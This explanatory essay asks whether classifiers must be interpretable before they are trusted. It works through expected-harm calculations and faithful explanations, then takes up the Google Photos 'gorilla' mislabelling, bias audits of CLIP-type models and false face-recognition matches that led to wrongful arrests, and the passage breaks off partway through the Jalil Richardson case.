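# Whether classifiers must be interpretable before they can be trusted in use

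## Accuracy, harm and explanation: the background

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photo or a patient record, to one of a set of categories. Email filters separate spam from legitimate mail, hospital software marks scans that may show a tumour, and banks use classifiers to predict which loan applicants will repay. Most modern classifiers learn their rules from data, and these can be too complex for even the developers to follow. Some researchers and regulators hold that nobody should rely on a classifier until people can see what its output depends on. Others would accept a good record in tests, or rules about what users may do with the output.

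### How a classifier learns, and how developers score it

Developers start with labelled examples, which are inputs whose correct category somebody has already recorded. A training procedure runs the classifier on these examples, compares the outputs with the labels and adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to reduce the mismatch, usually over many passes. A feature is any property of the input that can affect the output, such as an applicant's income or the brightness of one corner of a photo. Nobody has to specify which features the classifier should use, because training favours whichever ones predict the labels.

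A trained two-category classifier typically computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold. A false positive is an input the classifier flags that does not belong to the target category, and a false negative is an input it fails to flag that does belong. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

A classifier could do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers set some labelled examples aside before training and test the finished classifier on these held-out data. They usually report accuracy, the share of cases the classifier gets right, which counts every error alike. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences and see how researchers score two-category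 classifiers. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three conferences, and more than half of the papers used it.

High accuracy can hide a great deal when true cases are rare. Take an invented search for 100 wanted people in a crowd of a million. The classifier flags 95 of the 100, and 1,000 innocent people besides. Its accuracy is 99.9%. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that it flags correctly, is 95 out of 1,095, or about 9%, so a guard who stops everyone the system flags will be wrong ten times out of eleven. (A program that never flags anybody would beat it on accuracy, with 99.99%.)

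### Expected harm

Precision still treats one false positive as being as bad as another. Expected harm does not: it multiplies the number of errors of each kind by the cost of that kind and sums over all kinds,

$$H = \sum_k n_k \, c_k$$

where $n_k$ is the number of errors of kind $k$ and $c_k$ is the cost of one such error.

Suppose two models each label a million photos. Model A makes 10,000 errors, all trivial, such as labelling a muffin as a cupcake, and each has a harm score of 1. Model B makes 5,000 errors, but 100 of them are grave and have a harm score of 1,000 each.

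| | Trivial errors | Grave errors | Accuracy | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10,000 | 0 | 99.0% | 10,000 |
| Model B | 4,900 | 100 | 99.5% | 4,900 + 100,000 = 104,900 |

Model B is the more accurate of the two but does more than ten times as much harm. This ranking does not depend on the exact figure of 1,000. With these error counts, B does more harm whenever a grave error is more than 51 times as harmful as a trivial one.

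The losses assigned to errors are a matter of judgment, since someone has to decide that a grave error is as bad as 1,000 trivial ones, and no measurement can settle that. Ranking classifiers by accuracy also involves such a judgment, as Flores and colleagues show for two categories. They assign a loss of $c$ to a false positive and $1-c$ to a false negative. If the classifier gives a case probability $p$ of belonging to the category, flagging it has an expected loss of $(1-p)c$, and leaving it alone has an expected loss of $p(1-c)$. Flagging has the lower expected loss exactly when $p$ exceeds $c$. So if a false positive is nine times as bad as a false negative, $c$ is 0.9, and only cases with a probability above 90% should be flagged. Ranking classifiers by accuracy amounts to setting $c$ at one half. In criminal sentencing, Flores and colleagues point out, that would treat wrongful imprisonment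 and wrongful release as equally bad.

The same reasoning extends to many categories. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) states the rule, which is to assign a cost to every possible confusion and choose the category with the lowest expected cost, even if it isn't the most probable. A program that follows this rule can avoid some serious errors without anyone understanding how it calculates its probabilities, provided that the probabilities are sound and someone listed the serious confusions in advance.

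That proviso is demanding because the harm from an error can differ from case to case. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) gives the example of fraud detection, where the loss from a missed fraud is whatever sum the fraudster took. The harm also varies in photo labelling. Labelling an animal as the wrong species and labelling a person as an animal are both false positives, but the second, which Google Photos did in 2015, is far more offensive.

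### Features, shortcuts and explanations

Counting a classifier's errors does not explain why it makes them. One common reason is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. If most training photos of wolves have snow in the background, a classifier can learn to recognise wolves by the snow. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) traces many failures of current systems to shortcuts, which it describes as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. Testing on held-out data from the same collection as the training data is unlikely to expose the shortcut, because most of the held-out wolves stand in snow too. External validation, which tests a model on data from other places or sources, is more likely to expose it. Examining the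 features the classifier uses might also expose it, and much of the case for interpretability rests on that possibility.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) argued that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning, even among the researchers who published on it. Still, the distinction between interpretable models and black boxes has held up reasonably well. An interpretable model is simple or constrained enough that people can follow how it reaches its output, such as a short list of if-then rules or a points system with a few entries. A black box is a model that people cannot follow, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. For a black box, the alternative is a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Some of these methods highlight the parts of a photo or text that supposedly mattered. Others fit a second,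 simpler model that imitates the black box.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that a second model built to imitate a classifier may reproduce its outputs almost perfectly and still rely on completely different features. An explanation based on those features may be plausible, meaning that it convinces the people who read it, but it is not faithful, because it does not name the features the classifier actually used.

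Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, invent a system to show that an explanation can help users without being faithful to the model's computation. The system highlights parts of a text to "explain" each output. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights have nothing to do with what the model computed. User performance therefore cannot establish that an explanation is faithful. Human judgement of the explanation cannot establish this either, because a person who could tell which features the model used would not need the explanation.

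Testers can check an explanation by changing the model or its input. If the explanation identifies certain words as decisive, they can delete those words and see whether the output changes. A cruder check is to scramble the model's internal numbers and see whether the explanation changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites earlier work on explanation methods whose output stays the same after scrambling, which means they reveal nothing about the model. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard for claims about a model's inner parts: altering a part should change the target behaviour as predicted and leave unrelated behaviour intact.

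None of these checks is conclusive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because each check makes its own assumptions and the results can vary with the task and the model. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) responds by proposing to sort methods into tiers by the strength of the evidence for them. Jacovi and Goldberg had already concluded that a strictly faithful explanation of a complex model will probably never exist, because any explanation loses something by simplifying, so they would ask how faithful an explanation is and for which inputs.

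Interpretable models seem to avoid the problem because each is its own explanation, which is why Rudin recommends them. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this aim but want proof in each case. They cite attention, a component of language models that assigns weights to the words of a text. Some researchers took these weights as a built-in explanation of the output, until later experiments cast doubt on whether the weights reflected the model's reasoning.

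### Trust, and being worthy of it

A convincing explanation can make people trust a classifier that does not deserve it. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) therefore separate trust, an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, a property of the system, and either can exist without the other. A system is trustworthy with respect to a particular expectation, such as being correct or not discriminating by race, if it can meet that expectation. Users trust it if they believe it can do so and accept the risk of being wrong.

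On their account, trust in a system is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. They suggest testing this by measuring how much users trust a system, secretly making the system worse, and measuring again. If trust stays the same, it came from something else, perhaps an attractive screen design.

Warranted trust can come from reasoning or from a track record. A patient may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies, and a user may trust a classifier after seeing how it works. The user's trust is warranted only if they understand the process and have some prior idea of what good reasoning on that task looks like. A layman who reads a clear set of rules for a specialist diagnosis still can't tell whether the rules are good. A patient may also trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses, and a user may trust a classifier that did well in tests, provided that the tests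 resemble the cases to come and measure what the user cares about. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, also lists an account of the reasons for a decision separately from an account of the steps taken to secure accuracy and reliability.

Explanations can also lower trust, and sometimes should. In the experiments reported in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), people saw charts of how biased models behaved. Charts that people understood better made them notice more bias and trust the models less. By the definitions of Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, that looks like a success, since the distrust was warranted.

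### The strict requirement and three rivals

The strict requirement is that nobody should trust a classifier in use until people can see which features it uses. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) comes close to this position. It calls interpretability a necessary part of trusting and validating a model, although it grants that some applications need very little of it. The argument for the strict requirement concerns shortcuts that a classifier may have learned. Testing reveals such a fault only if the test data trigger it, whereas a person who sees the features may spot it before it does any damage.

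The best evidence for the requirement would be a classifier that passed thorough tests, including external validation, and then did serious harm through a feature that any informed person would have rejected on seeing it. Evidence against it would include black boxes with long, well-documented records of safe use, and serious errors from classifiers whose features all looked sensible. The word "actually" also matters, because it means that explanations must be faithful. If faithfulness is always a matter of degree, supporters of the requirement have to say how much is enough, and wherever no available method achieves that, the requirement is in effect a ban on black boxes.

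A milder position asks for interpretability only where the stakes are high. Rudin holds this position, as does *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which argues that even one false positive or false negative may be too many in high-stakes decisions. The American *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* likewise calls for explanations in proportion to risk. Evidence that opaque classifiers do lasting damage in courts and hospitals but only minor damage elsewhere would support this position. It would be harder to defend if people cannot tell beforehand which uses are high-stakes. For example, *The Secrets of Machine Learning* lists image classification on the internet as a low-stakes use, although the Google Photos error had occurred four years earlier.

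Others hold that tested reliability is enough. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defend a limited version of this view. They argue that a system needs no explanation when bad results have no significant consequences, or when the problem is so well studied and validated in real use that people trust the system despite its imperfections. One of their examples is aircraft collision avoidance, where the stakes are high. They limit the argument by noting that, for complex tasks, nobody can list every situation in which a system might fail.

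A test can miss errors that are rare but grave. Model B in the invented photo example makes one grave error in every 10,000 photos, so a test on 10,000 photos has a 37% chance of containing none. To do less harm than model A while making 5,000 errors in total, B could make at most five grave errors in a million photos. A developer would need about 600,000 test photos without a single grave error to be 95% confident of a rate that low from testing alone. Trials in real use would be strong evidence for relying on tests if they were large enough to count the grave errors separately and were run somewhere other than where the training data came from. If a model passed such trials and then did serious harm through a shortcut, that would be strong evidence against relying on tests.

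The remaining rival position places the safeguard outside the classifier, in how people use its output. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European data protection law, restricts automated decisions with significant effects and requires safeguards that include a right to human intervention. Orgad and colleagues describe systems that pass doubtful cases to another method. Open Rights Group's *AI and the UK Public Sector* (2026) lists institutional measures such as authorisation for each use, periodic audits and compulsory incident reporting. This position would gain support if the same classifier, with the same error rate, did much less harm after the rules for its use changed. Evidence against it would include reviewers who approve outputs without checking them, or who try to check them but have no independent way to tell whether an output is wrong. Some errors also leave no time for review, because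 an insulting label harms the person as soon as they see it.

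## Google Photos and people labelled as animals

### What happened in June 2015

On Sunday 28 June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old freelance web developer, was scrolling through his pictures in Google Photos, an app released the month before. It had begun to sort photos into folders by what they showed. According to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), the software had correctly identified his brother's graduation but had filed concert photos of Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, under "gorillas". The New York Times' *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (2021) reports that the folder held more than 80 photos from a concert nearly a year earlier, and that he might have let a single wrong tag go.

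Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter, and Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief social architect, contacted him. BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* quotes Zunger as calling the result "100% not OK" and placing it high on his list of bugs "you 'never' want to see happen". Google dealt with the immediate problem within 14 hours, and a spokeswoman said the company was "appalled and genuinely sorry". By 2 July, according to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'*, Google had temporarily removed the "gorilla" tag from the app. As longer-term fixes, Zunger promised more caution over which labels the app could attach to pictures of people and software that coped better with darker skin.

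### Dogs, seals and gorillas

Zunger said at the time that Google had also had problems with labelling people of all races as dogs. In a fuller version of his remarks in Mic's *Google Just Misidentified 2 African-Americans in the Most Racist Way Possible*, he said that until recently the program had confused white faces with dogs and seals. He said the difficulties included obscured faces and the need for different contrast processing for different skin tones and lighting. A 2015 report in the AI Incident Database says that in May of that year the photo-sharing site Flickr's software also tagged both black and white people as "animals" and "apes".

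Accuracy counts a white man in the "dogs" folder and a Black woman in the "gorillas" folder as one error each. The first error is silly and most people would laugh at it. The second repeats a slur, and Alciné explained to WNYC that people had long compared Black people to apes, a habit he traced back to slavery. Any sensible calculation of expected harm would give the two errors very different costs. (Zunger gave no figures for how often each of them happened, so his remark does not show that the app treated all races equally well.)

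That difference in harm comes from history, which isn't in the pixels. Training that counts all mistakes equally won't teach a classifier to avoid one of them in particular. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told WNYC that people would have to tell the machine why specific mistakes were wrong, with thousands or millions of examples, and that companies had to decide whether to use such systems knowing that there would be mistakes. Alternatively, someone can list the worst confusions beforehand and guard against them. If Zunger meant his remark about his list literally, someone at Google had thought of this one. But Google had no check that would have detected it.

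### Why nobody caught it before launch

Alciné's first question to the BBC was what kind of images and people Google had used in training. Eight years later, two former Google employees who had worked on the technology gave an answer in The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023). They said that the training collection had contained too few photos of Black people, and that Google had missed the problem because it had not asked enough employees to try the feature before releasing it.

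This is probably the best account available, but it rests on two anonymous recollections, and other accounts exist. In a later essay, Alciné recalls public figures defending Google by saying it had taken care to include "diverse people" in its photo collection. He replies that having enough data to satisfy internal testers is different from preventing the harm. Zunger's point about contrast suggests that the images may have contained less usable detail for darker faces. These explanations could all be true. Kayser-Bril, in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, adds that the people who tagged the training images might have used racist labels, and concludes that nobody can identify the precise causes without an independent audit.

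A faithful method for marking the parts of a photo that contributed to a label would not, on its own, have revealed the error to Google's developers in the spring of 2015. They almost certainly had no such method. Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) quoted Baishakhi Ray, an expert in software reliability, as saying that researchers still did not know concretely what such models learn. On correctly labelled gorillas, the method would have shown that the dark face and the shape of the nose mattered. This would have alarmed nobody, because gorillas do have dark faces, whereas anyone can see that the snow behind a wolf is not part of the animal. The error lay in where the classifier drew the line between gorillas and people whom its training data hardly covered, and a picture of a gorilla does not show where that line runs. The developers would have had to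 run the method on photos of dark-skinned people, and if one of those had been labelled "gorilla", they would have found the error without needing the explanation.

An explanation might still have given an earlier warning. If darkening a face raises the "gorilla" score of a photo that the app still labels correctly, a developer who notices this knows that the app may mislabel other photos. I think this is the best argument for the strict requirement in this case, though a developer could discover the problem without seeing inside the classifier.

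AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that investigates automated systems, ran that kind of check from outside. A Berlin lawyer had told the group that his iPhone labelled some pictures of Black people "Animal". Kayser-Bril found that a slight change to the image removed the label. He then tried cartoon characters in Google Vision, an online labelling service. In most cases, adding a dark overlay to a character's skin made the service label it as an animal instead of a human. He had no access to either company's model, but changing one property of the input and watching the output showed that skin tone affected the label.

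However, tests on a few images cannot show how common a fault is. In April 2020 the same group had found that Google Vision labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand "gun", and that a salmon-coloured overlay on the hand changed the label to "monocular". Google apologised, but said it had found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones and "no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone". AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* also quotes Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher who tried several images herself and thought the labels might be inaccurate without being statistically biased. Determining whether there is such a bias would require tests on many images of many people.

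The number of people matters more than the number of photos, because this kind of error tends to recur across photos of the same people. Alciné's folder held more than 80 photos of the same concert, so a tester who contributed thousands of photos of the same few friends might have seen dozens of errors or none. If the error would have affected one Black tester in seven, a group of 20 would have had a 95% chance of including someone affected. If it would have affected only one in a thousand, the same group would have had a 2% chance, and Google would have needed about 3,000 Black testers to reach 95%. The true rate in 2015 is unknown, though the former employees evidently believed that a larger internal trial would have been enough.

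A later episode gives their view some support, because internal testing caught much the same error before the public did. Years after the Photos error, Google was developing a Nest home-security camera that used AI to judge whether a person on the property was familiar. During testing, the camera mistook some Black people for animals, and Google rushed to fix the fault before customers had access to the product. The New York Times reported this based on an account from one person who worked at Google at the time, and did not explain how the testers found the fault or what the fix was.

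### Blocking the label

Google had removed the "gorilla" tag "for the time being", but it was still missing in 2018, when Wired ran three tests of Google Photos. The first test used 40,000 images, including many of animals. The app easily found pandas and poodles but returned no results for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". It found baboons, gibbons, marmosets and orangutans, and also capuchin and colobus monkeys if the search left out the word "monkey". In the second test, Wired uploaded 20 photos of chimpanzees and gorillas from two nonprofits, and could find some of them only by searching for "forest", "jungle" or "zoo". The third test used more than 10,000 images from facial-recognition research. Searches for "black man" and "black woman" returned black-and-white photographs, and "African american" returned a grazing antelope. Google confirmed that it had blocked "gorilla"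 after the 2015 incident and was also blocking "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey".

The New York Times repeated the test in May 2023, comparing four companies' products on 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos, but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Apple Photos gave similar results, except that a search for gorillas returned a picture of Gorilla Tape, in which the word was visible. Both found lemurs, which look much less like people. Microsoft OneDrive found no animals at all. Amazon Photos returned results for every search, but showed a range of primates for "gorilla".

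Searches for baboons and orangutans had returned results in 2018, so Google seems to have widened the block since then. Its spokesman said the company had decided that the benefit of labelling anything as a monkey or ape "does not outweigh the risk of harm". The underlying classifier may well recognise apes. When the reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a visual search tool, it did not name the animal but returned photos of other gorillas.

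These tests show that the companies suppress the label, so no one can tell from the results whether the software would still apply it to a person.

The latest known test of this kind is from May 2023. It predates Ask Photos, a search feature that uses Google's Gemini models to interpret both the question and the pictures. Google's 2024 announcement, *Ask Photos*, promises "layers of safeguards" but doesn't list what they cover. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, reports complaints about inaccurate results, but these can't replace a test with known images. Google still blocks some search terms. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (August 2026) reports that both Ask Photos and the older search returned nothing for "cannabis" or "marijuana", while "hemp" found the same pictures. Similarly, in 2018, searching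 for "capuchin" found pictures of those monkeys even though "monkey" was blocked.

Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and joined the company after the incident, supported removing the gorilla label "at least for a while". She weighed how often anybody needs to label a gorilla against the harm of repeating a racist stereotype, and found the benefit too small. Her argument fits the rule of choosing the label with the lowest expected cost. Let $b$ be the benefit of labelling a gorilla correctly, $c$ the harm of putting that label on a person, and $p$ the probability that the photo shows a person. Assuming that the photo shows one or the other, the label is worth using only if

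$$(1-p)\,b > p\,c, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \frac{b}{b+c}.$$

If the harm is a million times the benefit, the app should apply the label "gorilla" only when the chance that the photo shows a person is below about one in a million. Nobody has good reason to trust a classifier's probabilities to that precision, least of all for people who were scarce in its training data. Google used a milder remedy for the "gun" label, which its software showed only at a high level of certainty. With a large enough $c$, that approach has the same effect as blocking the label.

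Mitchell also pointed out that with billions of users, even a glitch that affects one person in a billion will surface. Google said in 2024 that people upload over 6 billion photos a day. If Mitchell's rate applied to photos instead of users, there would be about six errors a day, or 2,190 a year. If each person affected had 80 mislabelled photos, as in Alciné's folder, that would be about 27 people a year. On the app's tenth anniversary, Google said it stored over 9 trillion photos and videos. Relabelling them all at the same rate would produce another 9,000 errors.

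Testing could not confirm a rate that low in advance. To be 95% confident of it, people would have to check about 3 billion test photos and find no errors. A modest trial with the right people might have caught the 2015 fault, but neither a feasible trial nor a list of features could show that the label had become safe at Google's scale.

The objection to blocking a label is that it leaves the fault in place. Alciné was dismayed in 2023 to learn how little had changed. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer-vision researcher, asked how people could trust the software in other settings if Google had not solved this problem. AlgorithmWatch's cartoon tests give the objection some support, because Google Vision labelled darker-skinned characters "Mammal", which a ban on the word "gorilla" does not prevent. The Nest error also occurred in a product that the Photos block did not cover.

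Ordóñez speculated that Google and Apple might by then be able to tell primates from people but not want to take the risk. That is quite possible, and Google says it has diversified its image datasets, but outsiders cannot confirm it in Google Photos while the block stands. A company can block a label and repair the model at the same time, so the objection is to treating the block as the repair. The block has protected users of the app well, though it leaves out some monkey pictures, and it required no insight into the classifier's features. It caused little inconvenience because hardly anyone needs the label, whereas a hospital could not drop the label "tumour" in the same way.

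### Audits of image-text models

Researchers can more freely test models that they can run themselves. The best-known of these is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pairs of images and texts from the internet. It scores how well an image matches any piece of text, so a user can turn it into a classifier by typing a list of labels and taking the closest match. The audits below cover models that are now several years old, and none measures the error rate of a current product.

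Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, gave the model 10,000 face images from FairFace, a dataset that records race, gender and age. The list of labels contained FairFace's own categories, four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three crime-related ones ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). CLIP put 4.9% of the faces into a non-human category. The rates differed widely by group:

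| FairFace group | Non-human label | Crime-related label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

Adding the two columns gives 30.8% for Black faces and 30.4% for White ones. As with Zunger's example of dogs and gorillas, a developer who counted all offensive labels together would conclude that CLIP treated the two groups about equally, and would miss that it labelled Black people as animals more than twice as often as White people.

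CLIP also labelled children badly, giving 35% of those aged three to nine either a non-human or a crime-related label. When Agarwal and colleagues added the label "child" to the list, that figure fell to 4.3%, although the model had not changed. For people in their twenties, it fell only from 16.3% to 15.0%. Part of the fault therefore lay in a list that offered no good label for a child, and whoever writes the list can correct that without knowing anything about the model's features. Google's removal of a label had also reduced harm.

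Adding training data, the obvious remedy if the former Google employees were right about the cause, can reduce one labelling error while increasing another. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested 14 CLIP-type models, some trained on 400 million image-text pairs and others on 2 billion. They used portraits of 597 people in identical grey T-shirts and eight possible labels: "human being" and the seven offensive labels from the CLIP audit. The models trained on more data were less likely to label people as apes. With more data, however, the probability of the label "criminal" rose by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men in the larger models, while it fell by 20% and 47% in the smaller ones. A developer who tested only for the 2015 error would have seen an improvement in every case and missed the new harm in the larger models.

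Better general performance did not close the gap between groups either. In *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024) had models label videos of people using about 1,000 everyday labels. They counted a result as harmful if most of a model's top five labels came from a list of primates, pigs and cockroaches. Averaged across models, this happened for 72.9% of the people with the darkest skin and 21.6% of those with the lightest. These rates are far higher than in the CLIP audit, probably because so few of the 1,000 labels suit a close-up of a face. BLIP-2, a newer model that beat CLIP on standard benchmarks, had rates of 44.5% and 6.7%. Both were below average, but the ratio between them was worse, at nearly seven to one.

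For 245 of the 5,566 people in this study, the harmful labels appeared in all their videos. This is further evidence that the errors cluster by person, so testers should recruit many people. Harmful labels were much rarer for people in face masks, and Hazirbas and colleagues infer that the models may rely on the mouth and nose. That may well be correct, but it would have been a poor warning of the errors, since most people would expect a classifier to use the mouth and nose to recognise a face.

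Another option is to examine the training data, which would have answered Alciné's question directly. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) does this for a collection of 400 million image-text pairs used to train many CLIP-type models. Automatic tools found the people in the images and labelled their apparent gender and race, producing about 200 million usable detections. White people made up about 28% of the detections, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. The tools could not assign a race in more than half of the cases. Among images whose captions contained crime-related words, the share of Black people was 51% higher than in the whole collection, the share of Middle Eastern people was 206% higher, and the share of White people was 22% lower.

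A count like this can reveal a shortage of Black faces before anybody trains a model, and it does not require anyone to explain the model's output. It is less clear how well such a count predicts what a model will do. Girrbach and colleagues found that simple co-occurrence in the data accounted for 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They did not test animal labels, so it is unknown how much of the 2015 error a count of Google's training photos would have predicted.

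## Face recognition and wrongful arrests

### How a face search works

When police use a classifier to identify someone from a photo, an error can send an innocent person to jail. Each category in such a system is a person. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union filed on behalf of Robert Dillon, a Florida man arrested after a false match, describes how such a system works. The software finds the face in the photo and converts it into a list of numbers called a template. It does the same for every photo in its database. It then scores how similar the new template is to each stored one and returns the stored faces with the highest scores.

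If $t$ is the template of the unknown face and $t_1, \dots, t_N$ are the stored templates, the top candidate is the $i$ that maximises $s(t, t_i)$. Somebody always has the highest score, even when the true person is not in the database. A threshold can make the system return nothing if every score falls below it. But a search for a suspect may return dozens or hundreds of candidates, and at most one of them is the right person.

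Some systems show the score as a percentage, which makes it look like a probability. But the score depends only on the two photos, while the probability that they show the same person also depends on how many lookalikes the database contains and whether the culprit is in it. FACES, a database run by a Florida sheriff's office, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If each image showed a different person, and one person in a million looked enough like a culprit to pass for him in a blurred picture, the database would contain about 38 innocent lookalikes.

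### The Western Australian trial

In 2026, police in Western Australia used face recognition for an easier task, spotting people they were already looking for. Between 22 June and 31 October they took marked vans to 43 locations, where cameras compared the faces of passers-by with a watch list. The list held around 4,000 people at the start, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. When a match scored above a set threshold, the system produced an alert, and officers decided whether to approach the person. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reported results for the first three months, and Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the final results.

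| | First three months | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 905,117 | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 209 | 292 |
| Incorrect alerts | 8 | 9 |
| Incorrect alerts as a share of scans | 0.0009% | 0.00065% |
| Incorrect alerts as a share of alerts | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| Arrests | 79 | 122 |

Over the whole trial, about one scan in 153,000 set off a false alert. About one alert in 32 pointed to the wrong person, so precision was also high, at almost 97%. The force publishes only the first of these rates, as evidence of "a high level of system accuracy".

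Bill Rowlings, who heads Civil Liberties Australia, would use court outcomes to measure the software's error rate instead. Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) reports his view that nobody will know the rate until the 122 people arrested have been tried, and that it would be 50% if half of them were not convicted. But the software's task was to recognise people on the list, and it can do that correctly even if a court later acquits them.

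A more serious gap is that the force gives no figure for missed matches. The table would be the same even if half the wanted people who passed the cameras had set off no alert. The force could measure missed matches by adding volunteers to the list and having them walk past the cameras. The figures also don't show how many different people the cameras scanned, because the system deletes the faces of people not on the list and so cannot detect repeat scans of the same person.

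The published totals also don't break down the false alerts by group. Before the trial, the Western Australia Police Force acknowledged in its *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026) that face recognition was less accurate for young children and that older studies had found higher error rates for ethnic minorities. It promised to monitor false alerts by age, sex and ethnicity. Nine errors are too few to reveal much about any group, so the evidence has to come from larger tests.

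Britain's National Physical Laboratory ran such a test on a system made by NEC, which Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* names as the Australian supplier. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time*, false positives increased and performance differed slightly between some groups at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, but the test found no statistically significant bias at 0.6 or higher. The Australian force calls its own threshold "conservative" but does not give the number on its page about the trial. It also cites evaluations by NIST, the American standards institute, without giving figures. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* notes that in NIST's continuing tests of database searches, performance varies with the algorithm, the test conditions and the demographic group.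 A good result for one system at a strict threshold is therefore weak evidence of how another system will perform when searching with a blurred picture.

Earlier live systems did much worse. When South Wales Police first used one, at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, 2,554 of its 2,632 alerts (97%) were wrong. By 2022 the force recorded no incorrect alerts. Officers could see how bad the first result was by counting the errors, without knowing which features the software used.

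The nine false alerts in Australia did limited harm. Police commissioner Col Blanch said that each led to a conversation and some questions, and that nobody was arrested. Sarah Schwartz of the Human Rights Law Centre replied that every wrong match involves a real person whom police may detain or investigate because of an algorithm's mistake.

Searching a larger database is riskier even if the software is equally good. Comparing 1.38 million scans with 4,000 listed people takes about 5.5 billion comparisons, so nine false alerts is about one for every 600 million comparisons. At that rate, a search through 38.5 million images would produce a false match about once in 16 searches. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the same strict threshold and photos as clear as those from the vans.

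### Angela Lipps and Jalil Richardson

In April and May 2025, police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating a woman who had used a fake US army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars. According to Thubron's *Grandmother spent six months in jail after AI facial recognition misidentified her*, detectives put the suspect's picture through face-recognition software, which pointed to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. An investigator compared the suspect with Lipps's driving licence and social media photos and concluded that their facial features, body type and hairstyle matched. Lipps says the Fargo police did not contact her before her arrest.

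US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail without bail before officers took her to North Dakota to face eight charges. Her lawyer there, Jay Greenwood, asked for her bank records. They showed that she had been buying cigarettes and depositing social security cheques in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles away, at the time of the fraud. She left jail on 24 December. She had been unable to pay her bills from jail and lost her home, her car and her dog.

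Reports differ on how long she was in jail. Thubron gives six months, while Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* gives four, five and six months in different places. She was arrested in July and released on 24 December, between 146 and 176 days later, so "four months" can only refer to her time in Tennessee. The court dismissed the case but left prosecutors free to bring it again, and Fargo's police chief, David Zibolski, said the investigation would continue.

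Jalil Richardson's case began in April 2025, when a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from somebody he had met in a supermarket car park. He reported the crime after learning the car was stolen. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* says that investigators ran surveillance footage of the seller through face-recognition software, which flagged Richardson as an 85% match. He lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. Investigators also showed a photo line-up to the witness and his brother.

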